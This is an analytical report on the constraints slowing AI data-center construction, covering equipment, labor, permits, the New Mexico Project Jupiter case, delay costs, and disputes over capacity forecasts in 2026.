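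Factories expand slowly, partly because manufacturers build large transformers to order and the skilled workers they need are scarce. Demand has risen and collapsed before, so manufacturers risk opening a new plant after the boom ends. Once a company decides to expand, the work takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Meanwhile, orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028.

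Buyers with cash get ahead by ordering early. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that deposits of 10 to 15% are now standard for a place in the queue for onsite power systems. If the plant costs $2.5 million to $7.7 million per megawatt of IT power, as calculated earlier, the deposit is $250,000 to $1.2 million per megawatt, or $250 million to $1.2 billion for a one-gigawatt site, paid years before any revenue.

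Chinese manufacturers add to the equipment supply. Several American companies now act as brokers for them, and some hyperscalers buy from them directly, though few admit it. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers and circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. They give no prices or delivery times, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A new tariff or import rule could also block these imports while an order is in production.

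### Labor

Skilled workers matter most near the end of a project, when electricians and pipefitters connect the equipment and commissioning engineers test it under load. This stage caused much of the delay at the New Jersey campus described earlier. A grid-connected site must also pass the grid operator's tests, which may require it to stay online through a brief grid fault. Song and colleagues say unexpected results can postpone the opening.

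There is much less evidence on labor than on equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe inflated wages and onsite housing at Abilene, and note that developers can bring workers in from across the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of a possible shortage of data-center engineers and recommend training and immigration. Neither study estimates how many months the shortage adds. At the largest sites, it seems to raise costs more than it limits construction, because owners can pay enough to fill the jobs. But an electrician who moves to Abilene leaves another project, so higher pay at one site doesn't let the industry finish more halls overall until more people have trained.

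Prefabrication saves labor instead of relocating it. Chinese builders have used it for years, while American AI data centers have only recently adopted it. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the hyperscalers that paid for housing in Abilene are increasingly using prefabrication at their next sites.

New electrical designs could make the labour shortage worse for a time. Some developers want to distribute direct current inside the building, which reduces conversion losses, but *Speed-to-Power* points out that the skilled workforce overwhelmingly specializes in alternating current.

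### Permits and local opposition

A data center needs land-use approval and usually an air permit for its generators. In the United States, a power plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides can count as a major source and face a stricter review. Developers therefore try to keep their estimated emissions just below the threshold, but regulators may reject an estimate that leaves too little margin.

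Land approval depends on local politics. A council can refuse to rezone farmland, or pass a moratorium, which freezes new permits while officials study the effects. At least 12 states had moratorium bills by April 2026, and at least four counties in Indiana had enacted moratoriums. Opponents can also obstruct projects in other ways. Near Detroit, a utility authority suspended the water supply to one data center for 12 months, according to Song and colleagues.

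These numbers may overstate how much capacity moratoria block. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoria had fallen almost entirely on places where nobody was about to build. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. A limit on new approvals mostly affects early-stage projects, which would not have opened for several years, so moratoria passed in 2026 are more likely to reduce capacity around 2029 than in 2027.

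Experienced developers prepare for refusals by holding land in several places. If they expect to lose a vote, they withdraw the proposal, because a formal rejection would give opponents elsewhere a precedent. They then redesign the project or move it to former industrial land or an area that needs fewer approvals. They also spend money on the community, as Microsoft did when it put $31 million into a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it back to the city for $10 a year. These methods are more reliable for keeping a developer's overall building program on schedule than for saving any particular site.

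### A campus waiting for gas in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, has run into most of these problems at once. STACK Infrastructure is building it for Oracle. The four large buildings planned for the campus would draw 2.45 GW, all generated onsite from natural gas.

| Date | Air permit | Gas pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | – | Contract sets a start date of 15 August 2026 |
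| November 2025 | State receives applications for two gas plants | – |
| January 2026 | State accepts the applications as complete | Pipeline company Transwestern asks for fast-track federal approval |
| March 2026 | State extends its review to July and orders a hearing | State Land Office refuses a route across state land |
| April 2026 | Oracle withdraws the turbine plans and turns to fuel cells | Federal staff object that historic-preservation approval is missing |
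| May 2026 | – | Federal regulator opens a full review |
| October 2026 | Oracle revises the fuel-cell design as permitting slips again | Start date is now 1 February 2027 |

The project's first problem was its air permit. The developer had divided the turbines between two plants and asked for a limit of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each. State engineers calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. The application for the second plant said that its 34 turbines would be a mix of two models "depending on availability for purchase". The turbine shortage made the permit harder to get, because the developer could not say exactly what it would install. The state received about 7,155 public comments and postponed its decision.

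Oracle then switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Lopez (2026), in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*, reported the company's announcement in June. The new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 93% less than the two limits combined. It would still emit a projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D’Ammassa, 2026).

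Fuel cells depend on the gas supply as much as turbines do. The pipeline contract covers 400,000 dekatherms a day, about what 2.45 GW of fuel cells would use at 50% efficiency, so the full campus needs nearly all of it. After the State Land Office refused the route, Transwestern told the federal regulator that there was no workable alternative. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the full federal review would take a long time and moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

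Later events have not clearly supported either date. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a secondary source drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that the pipeline is now due in February 2027 and that Oracle may truck in compressed gas at four times the price, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucks could get a first building running without the pipeline, but supplying the whole campus this way would be a much larger operation.

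Without an air permit, neither trucks nor a pipeline would help Project Jupiter. On 16 October, three days before the planned hearing, Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported another delay in the permit proceedings, while construction continued. The same day, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* announced a further redesign in response to the state's technical questions. Two weeks later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the permit timetable unrealistic, but neither the state's Environment Department nor a hearing officer would rule on it.

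Oracle therefore needs a permit, a fuel supply and working fuel cells within about seven months to meet its date, which leaves little room for another setback. The 2029 estimate looks too pessimistic if the pipeline meets its February date or Oracle uses trucks, but it is plausible if the federal review runs its full course. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) discusses what a bill now before Congress would have changed in this case.

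### What a year's delay costs

Whether a workaround is worth its price depends on the value of opening sooner. *Speed-to-Power* builds this value into the cost of electricity:

Speed-adjusted cost per kWh = present value of (plant + running costs + compute lost before opening) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

The study compares an onsite gas plant, a grid connection, and solar panels with batteries as ways to power a site with 100,000 H100s and a peak load of about 131 MW. It covers 4,317 locations across the United States and values lost compute at the $2.40 per H100-hour described earlier. In the model, solar takes two years to build, gas takes about four, and a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5, depending on the state.

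The grid is usually cheapest when only energy costs are counted. When the cost of lost compute is included, solar with direct-current wiring is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

A rough calculation shows that solar power is worth its extra cost if it is available at least a year or so before the grid connection. The solar system in West Texas delivers electricity at 27 cents per kWh, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. The site uses about 100 MW on average, so solar would cost about $190 million a year more. Over 25 years, at the study's discount rate of 7%, that extra cost has a present value of about $2.2 billion, close to the $2.1 billion it takes to rent 100,000 H100s for one year.

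The study argues more convincingly for building quickly than for using solar. It estimates that gas plants take three or four years because it assumes developers buy new turbines, but xAI and others opened much sooner with rented ones. If onsite gas takes 18 months, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, it would open before solar. The study's grid times are approximate because they come from the queues for new power plants, which may move at a different speed from the queues for data centers. The study also assumes that developers can get the hundreds or thousands of acres needed at this scale.

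The Carnegie study values delay differently. It models a 100 MW hyperscaler site with GB200 chips over 12 years, including revenue, taxes and replacement chips, and adds a resale value at the end. The site is worth roughly $10 billion in total. The model gives these losses:

| Change | Loss in value, 100 MW site in the United States |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
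| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Onsite turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

The figures for short delays are uneven because the model discounts by whole years. Most of the loss from a one-year delay comes from discounting, since the owner in effect earns the same profits a year later. At the model's 6% cost of capital, a one-year delay reduces the present value of $10 billion by about $570 million, close to the $543 million in the table.

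*Speed-to-Power* values a year's delay at $2.1 billion for 131 MW, or $1.6 billion per 100 MW, three times the Carnegie figure. The estimates differ because the studies make different assumptions about when the owner buys the chips. *Speed-to-Power* assumes they are already bought and idle, so the owner loses all the rent. In the Carnegie model, the owner buys most of them near the end of construction and can postpone that expense too.

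We can check both against the costs given earlier. Patel put the rent for compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. In Epoch's cost model, the annual cost is $8.7 million per megawatt, including $0.9 million for operation.

| When the owner buys the chips | Loss from a year's delay | Per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | Rent minus operating costs | $0.9–1.4 billion |
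| After the delay | Rent minus all yearly costs | $0.13–0.63 billion |

Each study's figure is near or above the top of the matching range, so both studies assume fairly high rents. The timing of the chip purchase affects these estimates more than any other choice. For owners who sign long-term chip contracts with fixed delivery dates, the estimates move toward those in the first row.

A year's delay to the full 2.45 GW New Mexico campus would cost about $13 billion, based on the Carnegie figure. If pipeline gas costs an assumed $4 per million British thermal units and trucked gas costs four times that, trucked gas would add about 8 cents per kWh, or $1.8 billion a year for the full campus. Even a workaround this expensive would cost far less than the delay, provided that it brings the opening forward.

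Delay also changes which countries attract data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They rank the American site second of ten in value and estimate that an extra year of delay would drop it to fifth. Their Emirati figure leaves out the effects of the war with Iran, but they separately estimate that in a long war a site there would be worth almost 8% less than an American one.

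### If compute gets cheaper

All these figures depend on the price of compute when the site opens. *Speed-to-Power* assumes a constant rent of $2.40 an hour, although the compute would be rented out several years from now. A solar site opens after two years and a site with a slow grid connection after five, so the choice between them depends on rents in the third, fourth and fifth years.

The study also tests other prices. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when a GPU-hour is worth $1.61. If rents start at $2.40 and fall by a fairly modest 11% a year, they average about $1.61 over those three years, and solar's advantage there disappears. If they fall by 20% a year, the average is $1.12, and the grid is cheaper there despite the wait.

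In the Carnegie model, each chip's rent falls as it ages, at rates based on past generations. But the rent starts at $10 an hour for a GB200, near the on-demand price in May 2026, and the model assumes that each later generation will be about as profitable as the last. A 5% change in revenue changes the site's value by about 8.5%. If the loss from delay shrinks in proportion, 11% less revenue would reduce the cost of a year's delay to about $440 million, the same as that of doubling the electricity price. The model's ranking of delay above power prices therefore holds only if it does not overestimate revenue by much.

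Rents have held up better than past declines would suggest. Patel reported new H100 contracts at $2.40 an hour when the chip was already several years old. Customers also pay extra for newer hardware, since a GB200 at $10 an hour costs about $4 per H100e. These prices make it valuable to build quickly, but they reflect a shortage that construction will eventually relieve.

The loss at one site can't simply be multiplied across the industry. If 10 GW of data centers opened a year late, the Carnegie figure would give a total loss of $54 billion. But compute would be scarcer, so the owners of data centers already running could charge more. Part of the late builders' loss would go to their competitors as a gain, and customers would pay higher prices for less compute.

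## How capacity under construction is measured, and the dispute over delays in 2026

The United States government publishes monthly data on power plants, but SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* points out that it publishes nothing comparable on data centers. Outsiders therefore estimate capacity from satellite images, permits, company announcements and applications for grid connections. Their estimates for American data centers due to open in 2026 range from 12 to 21 GW. One of these estimates led to a widely repeated claim that developers had delayed or canceled half of the year's projects.

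### From a satellite image to megawatts and chips

Before Epoch AI can measure a data center's capacity, it has to find the site. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite arrive about every three days and show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a chiller, Epoch needs commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

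To convert these counts into cooling capacity, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. A formula then gives the site's IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units remove from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

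Epoch then converts IT power to chips and H100e using the steps described earlier. It usually infers the chip model from what the owner had bought a quarter before the building opened.

The capacity of Colossus 2 can be estimated from both its cooling equipment and its chips. In September 2025 it had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW according to Epoch AI. SpaceX later disclosed that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean server power. Adding 14% for the network gives 239 MW of IT power. The cooling estimate was 16% lower than this chip-based estimate, which Epoch considers more reliable. At 2.53 H100e each, the 110,000 GPUs provide 278,000 H100e.

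The cooling model could be much further off, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on fan speed. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate. In practice, errors have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity. Where Epoch had some other reference, such as a chip count, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. (An Epoch AI page on build times gives a wider margin, a factor of 1.5.) But Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data, so its errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means between 714 and 1,400 MW for a site listed at 1,000 MW.

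Misidentified equipment causes worse errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. New Carlisle has no external chillers to count, so Epoch relies on roofs, generators, permits and company statements. Using several sources for one site narrows the range of estimates. For Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and uses 147 MW.

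A site's compute estimate can change sharply even when its power estimate barely changes. On 6 November 2026, according to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI lowered its power estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 199 to 197 MW but cut its compute estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, because it had changed its view of which chips the site contained.

Epoch AI can also revise its judgment of whether a finished building is running. Its June list gave Meta's Prometheus campus 760,000 H100e at the end of May, which would have been a record. On 31 August, an infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on only four of the six tents beside one of the campus's power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 H100e for the end of May and 536,000 for the end of August. Both figures are below the 686,000 that New Carlisle had in March, so Prometheus did not set a record.

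The same page, updated on 2 October, projected that Prometheus would reach 676 MW on 30 November. On that day, Epoch AI listed the site at exactly 676 MW. Epoch seems to count a planned expansion as open once its projected date arrives, unless new evidence contradicts it. Some of the "current" capacity in the database is therefore an unconfirmed forecast.

### What other trackers count

Announcement trackers list projects with the size and opening date that developers give. Anyone can announce a campus, so these lists contain many projects that will never open. They can also miss buildings that a hyperscaler puts up without publicity. Trackers also overcount when they assign a whole campus to the year its first building opens. The developer Cloudburst planned 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026, but according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates counted all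 1.2 GW for that year, 24 times the capacity due. Cleanview lists Colossus 2 as operating with a capacity of 1,563 MW, which is close to the 1,531 MW of IT power that Epoch projected in August for the completed site. At that time, Epoch put the operating part at 946 MW.

Queues for grid connections overstate construction even more. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, over 87% of it from data centers. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data-center requests to be phantom demand. If data centers account for 87% of the 410 GW, that leaves about 46 GW of real projects, or about an eighth of the data-center requests.

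A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires large-load applicants to prove they control a site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and accept power cuts when the grid is short of power. Speculative requests have slowed since. The fee is tiny next to the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center, so the site requirement probably deters more applicants. Across the United States, the queue for large loads grew from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt in June 2026, but construction did not double in that time.

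Paid industry models combine filings, satellite images and analysts' judgment. SemiAnalysis reviews each site dozens of times a year, and SynMax photographs 886 campuses every week. These models can filter out speculative projects, but most of the site-level data is available only to paying customers, so outsiders can't check it. The firms also compete, and each gains customers when a rival's numbers look unreliable.

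Epoch's database is open, so its errors are easier to find. It leaves out projects that have not started construction or seem unlikely to be completed, so speculative projects inflate its totals less. But it also misses many small sites and many sites outside the United States.

### How "half delayed" became "half canceled"

The dispute began with a February report by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which tracked 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no progress beyond the announcement. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so Sightline concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

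A 30 to 50% shortfall would still leave 8 to 11 GW opening in 2026. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat it. Sightline's forecast assumed that at least 3 GW would open from projects with no visible construction in February.

Delays on this scale also occurred in 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late and that developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%.

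On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. It reported that about 12 GW of data-center capacity was due in the United States in 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote that about a third of this, or 4 GW, was under construction, while Knuhtsen and colleagues give 5 GW. Tom's Hardware also wrote that close to half of the projects "are projected to be delayed or canceled", but its headline said that half had already been delayed or canceled.

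Later versions lost more of the detail. TechSpot presented Sightline's worldwide figures as American ones and gave the capacity without visible progress as 16 GW instead of 11 GW. Sightline changed its name to Currence in June. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a recent Currence outlook that repeated February's figures of 777 sites, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Readers could mistake these old numbers for evidence that construction had stalled for five months. In October, KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) still asked why nearly half of all planned projects were "delayed or canceled".

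Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied on 18 June with two arguments against the figure. First, they said Sightline had missed most of the construction. According to their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, not counting leased capacity. Second, they said most of the capacity Sightline classed as late had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One example was Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas due to open its first 300 MW that year. Its developer's website had little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the site. In SemiAnalysis's own model, such projects open in 2028 or later.

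As evidence that little had changed, the analysts reported that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for leased ones. A stable forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison between the forecast and the capacity that opened. The analysts also cited their forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June they could compare it only with the company's own guidance.

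SemiAnalysis sells the model it was defending, and Sightline has a similar interest. Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, introduced a data-center product in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, the letter announcing the new name, and said there that roughly half of announced American capacity would never get built. Both firms accept that many announced projects fail, but they disagree about whether those projects belong in a forecast for 2026.

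### Which side the deliveries favor

SynMax also sells a competing product, but it disagrees with both firms, so its data offer a partial check on them. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* examined a forecast of 21 GW for the United States, which it attributes to SemiAnalysis and the industrial database IIR Energy. Land had not yet been cleared for about 2 GW of this capacity. The other 19 GW had at least broken ground, almost four times what Sightline had counted. Few of those projects could have started after February and still be scheduled to open in 2026, so Sightline's figure was far too low.

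SynMax nevertheless considered 21 GW too high, because reaching it would require several more gigawatts to open faster than similar projects usually do. Its own forecast was 14 to 16 GW, which is a quarter to a third lower but still above the total of 12 GW that Bloomberg had reported as planned.

SynMax has also compared IIR's project list from 8 September 2025 with what happened. The list had 168 projects, with a combined 11 GW, due to open by the end of June 2026.

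| Outcome by the end of June 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Listed in September 2025 as due | 11 GW |
| Listed and opened on time | 5.5 GW |
| Opened, but added to the database after September | 5.3 GW |
| Total opened, as stated by SynMax | 10 GW |

The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, so SynMax's total of 10 GW must be rounded or cover a slightly different set. Either way, half of the listed capacity was late, but the market still delivered at least 90% of the listed total because projects missing from the original list made up for the late ones.

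This result supports Sightline's view that announced dates are unreliable, but it contradicts the idea that half of the construction had disappeared. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) similarly forecast that only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time, but that American data-center demand would still rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

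The 21 GW forecast looks doubtful by the same measure. If SynMax's count of openings starts on the date of the list, about 1 GW a month opened between September 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, the first half of 2026 added about 6 GW, and the second half would have to add 15 GW for the year's total to reach 21 GW. A total of 14 to 16 GW would require 8 to 10 GW in the second half, still considerably more than in the first.

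Reports from the second half of the year show construction growing, with no sign of mass cancellations. In August, Vincent (2026, *CBRE*) reported that the property firm CBRE had found record construction in the first half of 2026. Capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 GW, and only 1.4% of it was vacant. The same month, Vincent (2026, *Reports*) summarized research by Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute, which also found construction accelerating despite problems with power, workers and local opposition.

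The delays were also real. In the spring, the Financial Times used SynMax's images to identify projects likely to miss their dates by more than three months. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the companies denied the delays. SynMax said in July that projects already under construction were on schedule and that most delays arose before anyone cleared land. After the November elections, Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned American capacity faced new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Most of that capacity is in projects far too large and too early in development to affect 2026, and the estimate may include many projects that would have failed anyway.

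Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. The evidence so far supports both SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline's count missed most of the construction and Sightline's forecast that about half of the listed projects would be late.

### A test of Epoch's forecasts

Epoch AI's forecasts are easier to test because they are for specific sites and dates. On 4 November 2025, Epoch expected five data centers to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The table's figures for 30 November 2026 are facility power, calculated by multiplying Epoch's IT power figures by its default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for the others.

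| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power | Facility power | 1 GW reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | By mid-June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | 763 MW | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 811 MW | No |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | November 2026, estimated |

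Two of the five sites had reached 1 GW by the end of July and three by the end of November. Those three were about two to four months late, a noticeable error for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead, when many of the buildings already had roofs.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, about the site that the forecast called Fayetteville, treats the campus as complete since June. The campus fell short of the forecast because it is smaller than Epoch had thought. Two more buildings are going up there, but Epoch does not know whether they are for Microsoft. At Prometheus, the tents were ready before their gas power plants. On Epoch's current schedule, Prometheus will pass 1 GW in July 2027, 14 months late.

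The choice of PUE affects the dates more than the conclusions. At a PUE of 1.4, Fairwater Atlanta would have 890 MW and Prometheus 946 MW, both still below 1 GW, though Prometheus would pass that level in January 2027. Abilene is the exception, because a PUE of 1.2 would leave it just short, at 989 MW. But Epoch's estimate of 147 MW per building gives 1,176 MW for the whole campus, so 1.4 is the better assumption there.

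The five sites did better against their schedules as a group than individually. If each had met its date, they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power at the end of July. They had about 4.2 GW, or 84% of 5 GW, and passed 5 GW at the start of November. On 30 November they had 5.7 GW, partly because Colossus 2 had grown well beyond 1 GW.

Epoch AI also correctly forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026. It listed the site at 1,112,000 H100e on 27 November and at 1,475,000 three days later. Epoch's estimates were also much closer to the actual capacity than the owner's claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, while Epoch's satellite image showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a weak source. By Epoch's dates, the claim was about five months early.

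The list that Epoch AI published in June 2026 allows a second test, this time of compute:

| Site | Forecast in June | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e on 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October | Four months late |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million on 1 July | 1,112,000 on 15 June | On time |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | 770,000 on 30 November | Missed |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 270,000 on 31 October | 293,000 on 31 October | On time, unconfirmed |
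| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 1,019,000 on 1 November | On time, unconfirmed |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 on 15 November | At most 769,000 on 30 November | Missed |

For Lake Mariner and Abilene, the later date matches the forecast to the day, so Epoch may simply have kept its projection. Cedar Rapids did not appear among the five largest sites on 30 November, the smallest of which had 769,000 H100e. A month earlier, Epoch had cut its projection for the completed campus from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

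Some estimates also rose unexpectedly. The June list gave Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, 310,000 H100e with no further expansion, but by 27 November Epoch AI listed it at 637,000. The increase could reflect new construction or a different assumption about the site's chips.

### Discounting a pipeline by stage

These results suggest how much of a project list to believe. The percentages below are rough, and most are based on a single source. "On time" means by the date given in the list.

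| Stage | Opens on time within a year | Opens eventually | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid request only | Almost none | About 13% | Texas queue, as filtered by Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Announced, no land cleared | Almost none | About half | Zou and Taylor |
| Land cleared, date earlier than usual build times allow | About 30% | Most | SynMax's test |
| Land cleared, date in line with usual build times | About 90% | Nearly all | SynMax's test, by subtraction |

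The 30% and 90% rates for cleared land come from SynMax's comparison of listed opening dates with its own estimates. About 7.5 GW of the 11 GW had a listed date earlier than SynMax's median estimate or close to it, and 69% of that capacity was late. If SynMax's groups are consistent, only about 0.3 GW of the remaining 3.5 GW was late. Twelve projects had listed dates earlier than SynMax considered possible even with the fastest construction, and 11 of them missed those dates, by an average of 282 days. Both rates are best treated as starting points, because SynMax judged its own success and some of the listed projects may not have had cleared land.

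A project's opening date matters as much as its stage, because a lack of construction is evidence of delay only when less time remains than the building needs. According to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in the United States in 2027 was under construction in the spring of 2026. But a building that takes 12 to 18 months and is due in December 2027 can start as late as the second half of 2026.

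Even for a site with a roof and cooling equipment, Epoch's forecasts suggest allowing about three months for delays, and longer if the power plant is unfinished. A campus's capacity for a given year should include only the buildings due that year, and it should be converted to IT power before it is compared with chips.

Suppose a list shows 40 GW due in the next 12 months. Of this, 20 GW exists only as grid requests, 10 GW has been announced but has no cleared land, 6 GW has cleared land but unrealistic dates, and 4 GW has cleared land and realistic dates. After the discounts, the first 30 GW adds almost nothing within the year. The projects with cleared land add 5.4 GW, of which 1.8 GW comes from those with unrealistic dates and 3.6 GW from those with realistic dates.

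That estimate covers only the projects on the list, and a forecast for the whole market must also include those the list missed. In SynMax's test, the missed projects added almost as much capacity as the listed projects that opened on time. If the same held here, about 10.6 GW would open, which is roughly a quarter of the 40 GW on the list but twice what the discounts alone suggest. The correction would be smaller for a database that already tracks nearly every site, and larger for one built from press releases.

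## Whether buildings, chips or money limit deployment

To run more AI, a company needs a building with power, chips and money for both. Between late 2025 and late 2026, at least one company was short of each. Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in, Google had too few of its own chips to fill its data centers, and for about four months suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay.

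### How to tell which input is short

The number of chips in use is limited by both the number delivered and the data-center capacity ready for them. A shortage of one should therefore leave a surplus of the other, while a shortage of money reduces both.

| Sign | Buildings are short | Chips are short | Money is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | More than the normal delay explains | Few | Few, because buyers order less |
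| Finished halls | Fill as soon as they open | Stand partly empty | Few get started |
| Old chips | Owners remove them to free power | Owners keep them running | Owners keep them running |
| Fastest price rises | Turbines, transformers, sites with power | Memory, wafers, accelerators | Interest on loans to AI companies |
| Contract terms | Deposits for equipment, leases signed before completion | Orders that buyers can't cancel | Guarantees from a third party |
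| Rents for compute | High | High | High, if demand holds |

Rents are the easiest sign to observe. They show that compute as a whole is scarce, but not whether buildings, chips or money are the limit, because a shortage of any of the three would raise them. If newer chips were plentiful, Patel would expect the rent for an H100 to fall to about $1.00 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because the new chips do the same work for less. The AI labs that signed for H100s at $2.40 an hour paid more than twice the 2026 figure.

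At 688 H100s per megawatt, a rent of $2.40 an hour per H100 comes to $14.5 million per megawatt per year. In August, Patel put the going rate at $10 to 15 million in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* and said that rents were starting to rise. Epoch's cost model puts the yearly cost at $8.7 million, so owners charging Patel's rates could earn 15 to 70% more than their costs. Some customers could pay far more, since Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt.

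Price rises can show which input is scarce, but only where suppliers let prices move. The blogger Alderson found that a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. American data-center construction costs rose 13% in 2026. By this test, memory was much scarcer than buildings. But grid operators allocate connections through queues, so a shortage of power mainly causes longer waits.

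TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has kept its prices fairly stable and rations its capacity instead. Patel says that Nvidia got most of that capacity by committing early to orders it couldn't cancel. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% extra for 2026.

Owners have mostly kept their old chips, which suggests a chip shortage, but this is weak evidence because many old data halls couldn't cool the new racks anyway.

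### From chip packaging to powered halls

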